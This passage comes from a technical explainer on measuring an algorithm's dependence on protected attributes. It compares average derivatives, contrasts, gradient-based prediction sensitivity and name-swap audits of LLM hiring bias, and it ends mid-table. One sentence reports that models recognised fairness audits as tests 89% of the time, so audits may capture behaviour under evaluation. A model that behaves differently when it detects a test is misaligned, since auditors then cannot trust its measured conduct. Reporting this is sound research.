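PPD requires the hardest of these, at every combination of features. The trained network that Edström and colleagues use as a reference may not provide it, because a model with a small prediction error can have arbitrarily bad derivatives, as Klyne and Shah (2023) warn in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning*. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(2π · age) to a perfect model changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 0.063 per year, about three times the size of the −0.02 slope in the re-arrest example.

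### Why the average derivative is easier

An analyst who needs only the average derivative can avoid estimating the slope at each point. Let p(a|x) be the density of the attribute among people with features x. Integration by parts gives

∫ m′(a, x) p(a|x) da = [m(a, x) p(a|x)] − ∫ m(a, x) p′(a|x) da,

where the square bracket is the value at the highest age minus the value at the lowest. If the density falls to zero at both ends, the bracket vanishes. Since p′/p is the slope of log p, what remains is

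average derivative = mean of −(slope of log p(A|X)) · Y.

The slope of the outcome no longer appears, so we need only the outcomes and a weight for each person that depends on how ages are distributed. The weight is positive where the density of ages is falling, usually among people who are old for their features, and negative where it is rising. The average derivative is therefore a kind of contrast between people who are older and people who are younger than is typical for their features.

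#### The normal case

Suppose age is normally distributed given the other features, with mean μ(x) and variance s². The slope of the log density is −(a − μ(x))/s², so

average derivative = mean of (A − μ(X)) · Y / s².

This is the slope from a linear regression of the outcome on age, after adjusting age for the other features. It equals the average derivative even if the true curve is far from straight. For example, the insurer's U-shaped score, 0.0004(age − 45)², has derivative 0.0008(age − 45). If customers' ages are normal with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, this derivative averages −0.004. The covariance of age and score is −0.4, and dividing it by the variance of age, 100, gives the same value, −0.004.

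#### Ages that stop at 18

Criminal records and loan files often start abruptly at age 18, where the density is far from zero, so the bracket doesn't vanish. Suppose the number of people in a file falls off exponentially from age 18, with an average age of 33. The log density then has slope −1/15 at every age above 18, and the formula without the bracket gives the average outcome divided by 15. If 40% of people are re-arrested whatever their age, this formula gives a rise of 0.027 per year, although the true derivative is zero. The omitted bracket subtracts the re-arrest rate at 18 times the density at 18, which is also 0.027.

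Adding this term back requires estimating the level of the curve at exactly 18, which is harder than estimating an average. In the extreme case, ages are spread evenly from 18 to 70, and the average derivative is [m(70) − m(18)]/52. This is the contrast between the two ends divided by the distance between them, and the curve is hard to estimate at the ends because people there have neighbours on only one side. Klyne and Shah note, following earlier work by Newey and Stoker, that if the boundary condition fails, no estimator of the average derivative can have an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

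### Estimators of the average derivative

Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, gave each slope a weight equal to the density f(x) of the features at that point. Integrating by parts then gives

mean of f(X) · g′(X) = −2 · mean of Y · f′(X),

where g is the expected outcome. This avoids dividing by the density, which can produce enormous weights where people are rare. They estimate f′ by smoothing the data and prove that the error of the average shrinks like 1/√n, although each estimate of f′ converges more slowly. The reason is that each person contributes to the estimates for many neighbours, and much of the error cancels in the average.

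Their estimator can also be written as a weighted average, over all pairs of people, of the difference in outcome divided by the difference in attribute. Pairs who are far apart get little weight, so the estimator mostly averages short contrasts, each divided by its length. The method has two limitations for fairness work. It still requires the density to be zero at the edges, so it doesn't solve the problem at 18, and it requires every feature to be continuous, which excludes sex and charge degree.

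#### Correcting a machine learning model

Klyne and Shah start from a fitted model m̂ and an estimate r̂ of the slope of the log density, and average

m̂′(A, X) − r̂(A, X) · [Y − m̂(A, X)].

The first term is the model's slope, and the second uses the model's errors to correct it. If the model predicts too little for people who are older than their other features suggest and too much for people who are younger, its slope is too low, and the correction raises it. The remaining bias is the average product of the error in m̂ and the error in r̂. The estimator is called doubly robust because this bias is zero if either m̂ or r̂ is exactly right. At n = 10,000, two errors of about 0.1 would leave a bias of at most about 0.01, the size of the sampling error in an ordinary average. Klyne and Shah split the data into five parts and compute each part's terms with models trained on the other four,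 so that no model is evaluated on its own training data.

Tree-based models must be smoothed first because their slopes are zero or undefined. Klyne and Shah average the fitted function's predictions over a bell-shaped distribution of values centered on each person's attribute, then differentiate the result. They choose the widest distribution that doesn't noticeably worsen predictions on held-out data. This is a principled way to choose the step length for a tree, but it requires outcomes as well as predictions.

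In each of 18 simulated settings with 1,000 repetitions, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 87% of the time. For a competing method that used simple numerical differences and a quadratic model of the log density's slope, coverage was as low as 78%. A method that assumed a linear effect did very well when the effect was linear, but could miss the true value almost every time when it wasn't.

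The choice of method also matters on real data. Klyne and Shah estimated the average effect of income on net financial assets in a survey of 9,915 people:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Linear effect of income, flexible model of the other features | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Klyne and Shah's method | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Numerical differences, quadratic model | 0.39 | 0.05 |
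| Sparse regression on chosen functions | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The largest estimate is more than three times the smallest, and the standard errors don't reflect this difference. Klyne and Shah interpret the pattern as a sign that the effect is non-linear. Because the true value is unknown, the comparison can't establish which estimate is best, but an auditor who reports only one would understate the uncertainty.

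Klyne and Shah also point out that if the other features are continuous and we assume nothing more about the data, a test for a nonzero average derivative with a false positive rate of at most 5% will detect a real one at most 5% of the time. Every useful test therefore depends on some assumption about smoothness or the form of the model.

#### Choosing weights that are easy to estimate

Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2023), in *Optimally weighted average derivative effects*, change the target instead. They allow each slope to have a weight, and the boundary condition then requires only that the weight times the density be zero at the edges. One of their weighted averages is

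mean of cov(A, Y | X) / mean of var(A | X).

An analyst can compute it in three steps:

1. Predict the attribute from the other features, and subtract the prediction from each person's actual value.
2. Predict the outcome from the same features, leaving out the attribute, and subtract again.
3. Regress the second set of residuals on the first.

No step requires a density or a derivative, so tree-based models work without smoothing. Hines and colleagues prove that this average has the lowest variance bound in the class they consider when the outcome is equally noisy for everyone.

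Suppose ages are evenly spread from 18 to 70 and there are no other features. The regression slope then weights the slope at age a in proportion to (a − 18)(70 − a). The weight is highest at 44 and zero at both ends, so the cut-off at 18 causes no problems. For the tree whose prediction drops by 0.1 at age 25, the regression slope is −0.0013 per year, compared with an average rate of −0.0019, because the drop is near the edge of the age range and gets less weight.

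This weighted average may not suit a regulator, who may care about 18-year-olds as much as about 44-year-olds. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that critics may accuse them of "moving the goalposts". In their simulation, the unweighted average derivative is 0.5 but the weighted average is 0.36, because it gives more weight to people with features for which the attribute varies more, and those people have smaller slopes. They also study the average of cov(A, Y | X)/var(A | X), which equals 0.5 in the simulation. This average is harder to estimate because it divides by a separate variance for each value of X, and a variance close to zero produces an extreme weight.

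These formulas also work for a binary attribute. The average of the ratios becomes the adjusted contrast, and the ratio of the averages becomes an adjusted contrast that gives more weight to people whose features are common in both groups. An auditor can therefore use the same program for both age and sex, though the two results are in different units.

Even dividing people into age bands gives a weighted average of slopes. Subtracting the average outcome of people aged 45 or under from that of people over 45 gives the most weight to slopes near 45 and progressively less to slopes at younger and older ages. Hines and colleagues discourage using age bands, partly because the comparison doesn't correspond to any clear change in a person's age.

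#### What each method assumes about overlap

| Method | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Adjusted contrast | People with every combination of other features occur at both values |
| Powell and colleagues | The density of the features is continuous and falls to zero at the edges |
| Rothenhäusler and Yu | Anyone in the data could have had a slightly different attribute value; the density falls to zero in the tails |
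| Klyne and Shah | Every attribute value is possible for every kind of person, though it may be rare |
| Hines and colleagues, ratio of averages | The other features do not determine the attribute for everyone |
| Hines and colleagues, average of ratios | The attribute varies by at least some minimum amount for every kind of person |

The condition in the third row, local overlap, comes from *Incremental Causal Effects* (Rothenhäusler and Yu, 2019). If the data contain 45-year-olds with 15 prior offences, it must be possible for a 46-year-old to have 15 too, but the condition doesn't require any 20-year-olds with 15.

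The derivative also needs a weaker assumption about hidden causes than the contrast does. People in their twenties and people in their sixties grew up in different decades, and a dataset rarely records everything that follows from this. A contrast between ages 20 and 60 is causal only if the recorded features account for all such differences that matter. For the derivative, it is enough that among people of nearly the same age and with the same features, the hidden traits are unrelated to exact age or unrelated to the outcome.

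### Which of the two has the smaller error?

Rothenhäusler and Yu also compare the errors of the two measures. They assume that the attribute is normally distributed with constant variance given the other features, and that the regression model is flexible enough to represent both the true curve and the slope of the log density. Under these assumptions, the squared error of the average derivative in large samples is at most 1/(a1 − a0)² times the squared error of the contrast between a0 and a1.

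They read this as an advantage for the derivative when the two values are at least one unit apart. This depends on the choice of unit, since measuring age in decades would change which contrasts meet that condition. Multiplying the derivative by the length of the step removes the dependence. For example, the error in 20 times the average derivative is no larger than the error in the contrast over 20 years. If the function is curved, however, the two numbers estimate different quantities.

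Their simulations fit a cubic curve and compare the derivative with a contrast over one unit. Each entry is the root-mean-square error:

| Setting | People | Average derivative | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal attribute, even noise | 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Normal attribute, even noise | 50 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Heavier tails, even noise | 50 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Attribute spread evenly, more noise far from zero | 10 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
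| Attribute spread evenly, more noise far from zero | 50 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

In the last setting the attribute runs from −0.5 to 1.5, and the contrast compares −0.5 with 0.5, where the noise is moderate. The derivative is estimated less accurately than the contrast once the sample is reasonably large. When the attribute is evenly spread, the average derivative is the contrast between the two ends of its range divided by the length of the range, so it depends on the outcome at 1.5, where the noise is greatest. A dataset of ages that starts abruptly at 18 would have a similar weakness if outcomes were especially variable among the youngest people. Rothenhäusler and Yu recommend estimating the effect for a less noisy subgroup in such cases.

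The derivative also has the smaller error when there are many features. In a simulation with real genetic measurements as features and 1,000 records, the errors were 0.11 for the derivative and 0.15 for a contrast between two randomly chosen attribute values. All these settings have known, fairly smooth curves, so they are weak evidence about data in which the risk drops suddenly at a particular age.

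### Generalized demographic parity

An auditor who wants the group gap for age, without adjusting for anything, still has to choose which ages to compare. Generalized demographic parity avoids the choice by comparing every age with the whole population. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes using Expectation of Integral*, define it as

mean over A of abs [ average score at age A − average score of everyone ].

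If the average score falls by 0.01 per year of age and ages are spread evenly from 18 to 70, the measure is 0.01 × 13 = 0.13, where 13 years is the average distance from the mean age. For the insurer's U-shaped score with ages from 20 to 70, the measure is 0.064, even though the contrast between the youngest and oldest customers is zero.

For a binary attribute, the measure is 2q(1 − q) times the group gap, where q is one group's share of the population. In the eight-row loan table it is 25 points, half of the 50-point gap. If women were only 5% of applicants, the measure would be less than 5 points for the same gap. A small group, such as the few defendants over 65, can therefore face a large disadvantage even when the measure is low.

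Estimation is the main difficulty because few people share an exact age. Analysts can group ages into bins, but Kong and colleagues point out that the results can depend heavily on how the bins are chosen. The usual alternative is kernel smoothing, which estimates the average score at age 40 from everyone near 40 and gives more weight to people closer to that age.

Too little smoothing makes a fair predictor look unfair, because the absolute value turns random errors in both directions into positive numbers. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to age, and 1,000 people are spread over 53 whole-year ages. Each age's average score has a standard error of about 0.046, so the estimated measure will be about 0.037 even though the true value is zero. An auditor can estimate this baseline in a real dataset by repeatedly shuffling the ages among the people and recomputing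 the measure.

The first-order Sobol' index squares the differences instead of taking their absolute values, then divides by the total variance of the scores. Bénesse and colleagues prove that the error of its estimate shrinks like 1/√n and is approximately normal, so confidence intervals can be computed. They stress that the calculation needs only recorded inputs and outputs, so it works for an algorithm that the auditor can't rerun.

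### Maximal correlation and other measures of full dependence

Generalized demographic parity compares only average scores, so it does not detect when a predictor gives young people more variable scores with the same mean. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation is the highest correlation achievable between a function of the attribute and a function of the score. It detects any kind of dependence, because it is zero only if the attribute and the score are independent. For the insurer's curve, the ordinary correlation between age and score is zero when ages are evenly spread, but the maximal correlation is 1 because (age − 45)² determines the score exactly.

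The same generality makes the measure hard to estimate. If every person in a dataset has a different age and a different score, we can choose one function that gives each age an arbitrary number and another that gives the matching score the same number. The correlation in the dataset is then 1, even if age and score are unrelated. Practical estimators therefore have to restrict the functions, and the estimate depends on the restriction. According to Kong and colleagues, nobody knows how to estimate the measure accurately for continuous attributes.

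Maximal correlation also doesn't measure how large the dependence is. Dividing the insurer's score by a thousand would leave the maximal correlation at 1, even though age would then change the score by at most 0.00025. Derivatives and contrasts would both shrink by a factor of a thousand.

Similar problems affect other measures of full dependence. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) studies measures that compare the whole distribution of a continuous score between two groups. To compute these measures, one trains a classifier to predict a person's group from their score, then uses its probabilities to estimate the ratio of the two groups' score densities. The researchers computed the measures for 22 models on each of three datasets (law students, crime rates and insurance costs), then changed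 only the classifier.

Three closely related linear classifiers ranked the models by fairness in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. Replacing one of them with a polynomial kernel classifier gave rank correlations of 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three datasets, so the two orders were only weakly related. Two kernel classifiers disagreed even more, with correlations of 0.10, −0.58 and −0.67. In 40 artificial datasets, the disagreement grew as the groups moved further apart and overlapped less. The same loss of overlap makes adjusted contrasts imprecise. When the groups barely overlap, the classifier's probabilities approach 0 or 1, and small differences in those probabilities produce large differences in the ratio.

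## Measuring dependence when the attribute is not an input

An auditor can't change a protected attribute, or differentiate with respect to it, when it isn't an input. For example, a lender may have deleted the column for sex, and a written biography has no such column. A predictor can still respond to clues in the biography, such as a name, pronouns or a mention of a college softball team. If the auditor knows each person's sex, the group gap is still easy to calculate, but it doesn't isolate the predictor's response to these clues.

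Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, describe a hiring tool that computes the logistic function of (education − 5) + (hair length − 6) and does not take gender as an input. Hair length averages 2 for men and 10 for women. They suggest using the chain rule to measure the score's dependence on gender, by multiplying the slope of the score in hair length by the rate at which hair length changes with gender. Gender has two values in this example, so that rate is the difference between the group averages, about 8.

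The chain rule reveals the proxy but gives the wrong effect size. For an applicant with five years of education and a hair length of 2, the score's slope in hair length is 0.018, and multiplying it by an 8-unit change in hair length gives 0.14. Actually raising this applicant's hair length from 2 to 10 moves the score from 0.018 to 0.982, a contrast of 0.96. At a hair length of 6, the chain-rule product is 2, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

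A text has too many possible clues for anyone to work out such a rate for each by hand. Researchers have developed two ways around this, one for contrasts and one for derivatives.

### Swapping words

The contrast method replaces gendered words and runs the predictor again. Krishna and colleagues use a version from Garg and colleagues as a baseline. It turns "She practices dentistry" into "He practices dentistry" and adds up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities of all classes.

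The result depends on the word list. If the list has only pronouns and titles, the softball team stays in the text, so the result leaves out the predictor's response to softball. Adding softball to the list wouldn't help much, because it has no obvious male counterpart to swap in.

### Weighting the gradient

The derivative method began with tables that contained the attribute. In *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, Maughan and Near (2020) defined prediction sensitivity as the absolute slope of one person's prediction with respect to the protected attribute. They tried it on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The feature with the highest average slope was "relationship", ahead of both gender and race. They suspect it served as a proxy for gender, but their measure did not account for proxies.

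Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, addressed a different weakness, that a slope can change sharply between neighbouring points. They added random noise to a person's record many times and took the largest slope. The method still needed an explicit attribute, so it didn't work for text or images.

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, removed that requirement with a second model, the protected-status model, which predicts the attribute from the other features. For each person, they compute

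prediction sensitivity = sum over features of abs(slope of the protected-status model) × abs(slope of the predictor).

A feature contributes a lot to the measure if it both helps predict the attribute and affects the prediction. Training the protected-status model requires data from people whose attribute is known, but the sensitivity of a new prediction can be computed without knowing that person's attribute. A company can therefore run the measure alongside a deployed predictor and send predictions with high sensitivity to a human for review. Outsiders usually can't, because computing both slopes requires access to the models' internals.

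Maughan and colleagues warn of false positives, because the protected-status model may learn correlations that aren't causal. Taking absolute values can also produce false positives. Suppose women average one unit higher than men on two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each sex, and a score rises by 0.1 per unit of the first and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second. Raising both features by one unit leaves the score unchanged. But for a person whose predicted probability of being a woman is 0.5, the protected-status model's slope is 0.25 in each feature, so the sensitivity is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05.

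They also write that the measure won't produce false negatives if the protected-status model captures the correlations correctly. This seems too optimistic. When that model gives someone a 99% probability of being a woman, its slopes are about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 50%. The sensitivity is therefore 25 times smaller for her than for someone at 50%, even if the predictor has the same slopes for both. An alarm with a fixed threshold would be most likely to miss the people whose sex is most obvious from their records. Rescaling the weights to sum to one for each person, as Krishna and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

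A broader problem is that the protected-status model does not distinguish proxies from qualifications. A nursing degree gives some information about gender, but a classifier that predicts occupations should still use the degree. Where the law permits a protected attribute to influence predictions through qualifications, prediction sensitivity includes this permitted influence along with any that is forbidden.

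### The 2022 evaluation

No dataset records which individual predictions are unfair, so Maughan and colleagues made their own labels. They trained one predictor on the original data and another on the same data plus a copy of each person with sex or race switched and the outcome unchanged. They labeled the first predictor's prediction for a person unfair if the second predictor gave a different one. They then checked whether sensitivity was higher for the people whose predictions they had labeled unfair.

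The table gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen disagreement has a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen agreement. Random guessing would give 50%. Each figure is an average over 30 trials on the original test data.

| Dataset and attribute | After 10 passes of training | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| Adult, race | 57.5% | 66.7% |
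| COMPAS, sex | 77.7% | 76.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 79.2% | 74.8% |

These figures are well above chance, but they don't show that the measure detects dependence on sex or race. Two networks with different training data disagree mostly about people near the cut-off. The slope of a probability is also largest there, so the size of the gradient would help identify disagreements even if the weights were random. A comparison with an unweighted gradient would show how much the protected-status model adds, but the evaluation doesn't include one.

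The substitute labels also suit the method's purpose poorly. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that the doubled file changes only the protected entry and leaves correlated features alone, so the second predictor may still discriminate through proxies. Doubling the file also requires an explicit attribute, so the evaluation didn't test the protected-status model where it is most useful, which is when the attribute is missing.

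### Comparison with human judgements

Krishna and colleagues extended the idea to text. A word can't change gradually, but a network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and these can. Their measure, accumulated prediction sensitivity, is

P = wᵀJv,

where J holds the absolute slope of every class probability in every embedding number, w weights the classes and v weights the features. They gave all classes equal weight and tried several choices of v. A small step away from the embedding of "she" leads to a point that represents no word, so these slopes share a weakness with the slope for a binary attribute.

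They prove that P is zero for a predictor that satisfies "statistical parity", by which they mean that changing the protected entries never changes the output. This condition is a zero direct effect rather than equality between groups.

The experiment used two datasets. Bias in Bios contains biographies, and the classifier predicts which of 28 occupations each person has. Jigsaw Toxicity contains comments from Wikipedia talk pages, and the classifier labels each as toxic or not. At least three crowd workers judged whether each of 900 misclassified test examples per dataset looked biased by gender. By majority vote, they called about 55% of the biography predictions and 50% of the comment predictions biased. Agreement among the workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.43 for the biographies and 0.47 for the comments, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

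The next table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the majority judgement.

| Measure | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, all words weighted equally | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Word swapping | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Gradient, list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Gradient, list of gendered words, times embeddings | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| Gradient, protected-status model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
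| Gradient, protected-status model, times embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

Krishna and colleagues conclude that their measure matches human judgement better than word swapping does. The best variant clearly does, with 0.441 against 0.326 for biographies and 0.374 against 0.214 for comments. But that variant differs from word swapping in three ways, only one of which is the use of derivatives.

| Change | Gain, biographies | Gain, comments |
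|---|---|---|
| From swapping to a gradient, both with a list of gendered words | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| From the list to the protected-status model | 0.057 | 0.131 |
| Multiplying by the embeddings | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.115 | 0.160 |

Switching to derivatives accounts for about a tenth of the gain, a difference of 0.014 in correlation. With 900 examples, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so that difference could easily be chance. Most of the gain came from the choice of words and how much weight each received. The protected-status model gave weight to "she" and "her", but also to words such as "social" and "architecture", which no list of gendered words would include.

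Derivatives do better when measured by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. The switch then accounts for 15% of the total gain for biographies and 41% for comments. Krishna and colleagues didn't test a contrast that uses the protected-status model's words, for instance by deleting them and rerunning the classifier. Until someone does, we can't tell whether derivatives have any advantage beyond convenience. They are convenient because computing a gradient doesn't require a replacement for a word like "architecture".

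The best variant also depends on a good protected-status model. Their models identified gender correctly for 98.8% of biographies and 95.4% of comments. When they removed half of the women from the data for the biography model, the correlation fell to 0.259, below that of word swapping. With a protected-status model from the other dataset, the correlation was 0.365 for biographies and 0.238 for comments, still slightly better than word swapping. They recommend a list of gendered words when a strong protected-status model isn't available.

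#### What the annotators could see

All 900 examples in each dataset are errors, which Krishna and colleagues chose in order to find more biased predictions. Correct predictions can also depend on gender, as when a classifier recognises a nurse partly from the word "she", but the sample contains no such cases. The correlations might be quite different for correct predictions, which are far more numerous.

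The annotators also judged only whether a prediction looked biased. One example in their instructions was a prediction of "nurse" for Mary, who had 25 years of experience in data analytics. An annotator would mark this as biased even if the classifier made the same mistake about a man. The correlations therefore measure agreement with people's sense of a stereotype, not dependence on gender. This measure may favour the protected-status model, which learns the stereotypes in the data.

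These results also describe classifiers from 2022. The occupation classifier was an LSTM, a type of network that transformers have since largely replaced in language processing.

### Gradients and swaps in newer models

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on transformers used to detect hate speech, including the open language model Qwen3-4B. For each prediction, they swapped the words that identify a group and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class. They also measured the gradient at those same words, so the choice of words couldn't favour either method.

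They ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments that mention race by the size of this gradient. Swapping changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 points in the bottom half. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answer worked much worse. It flagged only 86 predictions, and swapping changed those less than the rest.

Gradients can therefore find most of the predictions that a swap would change. As in the 2022 evaluation, some of this agreement probably just reflects how close each prediction is to 50%.

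Computing the gradient took 0.24 seconds and about 20 gigabytes of memory per example. Integrated gradients, which add up slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one, took 1.8 seconds and 102 gigabytes. For a smooth model, those slopes add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two inputs, so integrated gradients divide this contrast among the words.

### Audits of language models in 2025 and 2026

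Employers can now use general language models to screen applicants, and auditors have responded with large word-swapping experiments. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The models answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone screen.

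GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a net advantage of 2.12 percentage points for White names. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Some, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear difference, and others favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women over men.

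Gao and colleagues report signed averages, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B had the 3.01-point gap, but changing the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Some of these changes may not be due to race, because a model may respond to a particular name. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a useful control that replaces one Black woman's name with another. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend using several names per group and measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. In their audit of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

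In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for men instead. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The male versions got estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, depending on the model and its instructions.

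Those versions differed in adjectives as well as names and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. Keita and colleagues therefore varied the adjectives and phrases separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four models and two sets of instructions. The male adjectives and phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The choice of words matters a lot, as it does for the gradient measures. It isn't obvious that the effect of the adjectives should count as dependence on gender, since a man who calls himself empathetic would presumably get a lower estimate too.

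The format of an audit can matter as much as the names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made 40,726 requests to five newer models about hiring, lending and triage, changing only names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. When the models ranked candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one. When all the candidates had identical applications, the models, given no hint, described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A simple name swap may therefore measure how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

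None of these audits uses gradients. Many of the models are proprietary, so auditors see only their outputs, but even audits of open models rely on swaps. Reasoning models add another obstacle, and Wang and colleagues excluded them because the models' predictions depended mainly on intermediate reasoning and not directly on the input text.

Recent work uses gradients more for repair. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, apply integrated gradients to a résumé scorer to find words that stand in for gender, then delete those words and retrain the scorer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses integrated gradients to locate neurons associated with bias and set their values to a constant.

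## Ranking models by each measure

A company choosing among candidate models, or a regulator comparing lenders, often only needs to know which predictor depends least on the protected attribute. If every predictor were linear in the attribute, the derivative and the contrast would give the same ranking, because each contrast would be the same multiple of the derivative. When predictors are nonlinear, the two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

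### Constructed reversals

Three simple models show how far apart the orders can be.

| Model | Formula | Derivative | Contrast between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × logistic function of 20(a − 0.5) | 0.0004 at both 0 and 1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2a | 0.2 everywhere | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 sin(10πa) | 2.0 on average, in absolute value | 0 |

Suppose first that a is sex, coded 0 or 1. Model A depends on sex twice as much as model B when measured by the contrast, but B depends on it about 550 times as much as A when measured by the derivative. The contrast gives the right order because everyone's value of a is either 0 or 1.

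The derivative fails because of where the auditor evaluates it. Almost all of A's rise happens close to a = 0.5, where its slope is 2.0, ten times B's. An auditor would therefore rank A as more dependent using slopes at the midpoint, but B using slopes at the recorded values.

Now suppose that a is continuous and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Model C's prediction rises and falls in five full waves over that range. Its mean absolute derivative is ten times B's, but its contrast between 0 and 1 is zero because the prediction ends where it began. This time the measures disagree because of the pair chosen for the contrast. Between 0.05 and 0.15, C's prediction changes by 0.2 and B's by only 0.02.

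An auditor who compared many random pairs would get a mean absolute contrast of 0.081 for C and 0.067 for B. On that measure, C depends on the attribute about a fifth more than B, far from both "ten times as much" and "not at all". The variance inequality permits this because it sets only an upper limit on contrasts for given slopes. The signed average derivative wouldn't show C's dependence either, because the rises and falls cancel.

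The results also depend on how precisely a is recorded. If the file rounds a to one decimal place, model C gives everyone the same prediction, but the absolute slope at every recorded value is 3.1.

#### A reversal between ordinary models

Nobody is likely to deploy model C, but the order can also change for two ordinary models that predict risk from age. Model D's predicted risk falls by 0.04 per year from age 18 to 25 and then stays flat, while model E's falls by 0.004 per year at every age.

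| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Average derivative, if 30% of people are under 25 | −0.012 | −0.004 |
| Average derivative, if 5% of people are under 25 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| Contrast between ages 20 and 60 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| Contrast between ages 30 and 60 | 0 | −0.12 |

D looks three times as dependent on age as E in a young population and half as dependent in an older one, although neither model has changed. The contrast doesn't vary with the population here, but its ranking of the two models reverses when the auditor replaces 20 with 30.

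A reversal of this kind can't happen if one model's slope is steeper than the other's at every age and for every kind of person, and neither slope changes sign. Every population and every pair of ages then gives the same order. An auditor can plot the two slopes against age for several kinds of people and see whether they cross. The slopes for D and E cross at age 25.

### Five predictors of re-arrest

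The most direct evidence from real data comes from Edström and colleagues, who scored five predictors of re-arrest with both measures. Of the Broward County defendants they kept, 60% were African-American, 40% were Caucasian, and four fifths were men. They disallowed direct influence of age, sex and race, but allowed influence through prior offences and charge degree (the seriousness of the charge).

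They first trained an unconstrained network. To limit overfitting, they split the data into five parts, predicted each part with a network trained on the other four, and then trained the final network to reproduce those predictions. Three more predictors came from fair tuning, which penalises forbidden slopes and departures from the unconstrained network's allowed slopes. The penalty on forbidden slopes had a weight of 10 in all three. The penalty on departures had a weight of 10 in FT 10, 1 in FT 1 and 0 in SPT 10. The fifth predictor, Marginalize, is the unconstrained network with everyone's protected attributes set to the average age and the most common race and sex.

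The researchers repeated these steps on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the original data. The table gives the averages, with 95% intervals for accuracy.

| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.69 (0.67–0.70) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| FT 10 | 0.66 (0.64–0.67) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| FT 1 | 0.65 (0.63–0.66) | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| SPT 10 | 0.64 (0.63–0.66) | 0.59 | 0.69 |
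| Marginalize | 0.63 (0.62–0.65) | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Since 47% of these people count as re-arrested, predicting "no" for everybody would be right 53% of the time. Removing the direct influence of age, race and sex lowers accuracy by several points, and the drop is about the same for all three ways of tuning.

Marginalize stands out only for its low F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who were re-arrested with the share of re-arrested people who were flagged. It ranks people nearly as well as the tuned predictors do, so the problem is probably the overall level of its scores. Entering the same age, race and sex for everyone can push too many logits below the cut-off. Derivatives and contrasts in logits can't detect such a shift, because adding a constant to every logit leaves both unchanged.

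#### Both measures side by side

The next table gives the full comparison. Each entry is an average absolute value in logits with its 95% interval. A plain 0 means the average and both ends of the interval round to zero. For race and sex, the entry averages the absolute value of the derivative or contrast. For charge degree, whose influence is allowed, it averages the absolute difference from the unconstrained network's derivative or contrast, so that network scores zero by definition. Lower is better for every entry.

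| Measure | Unconstrained | FT 10 | FT 1 | SPT 10 | Marginalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
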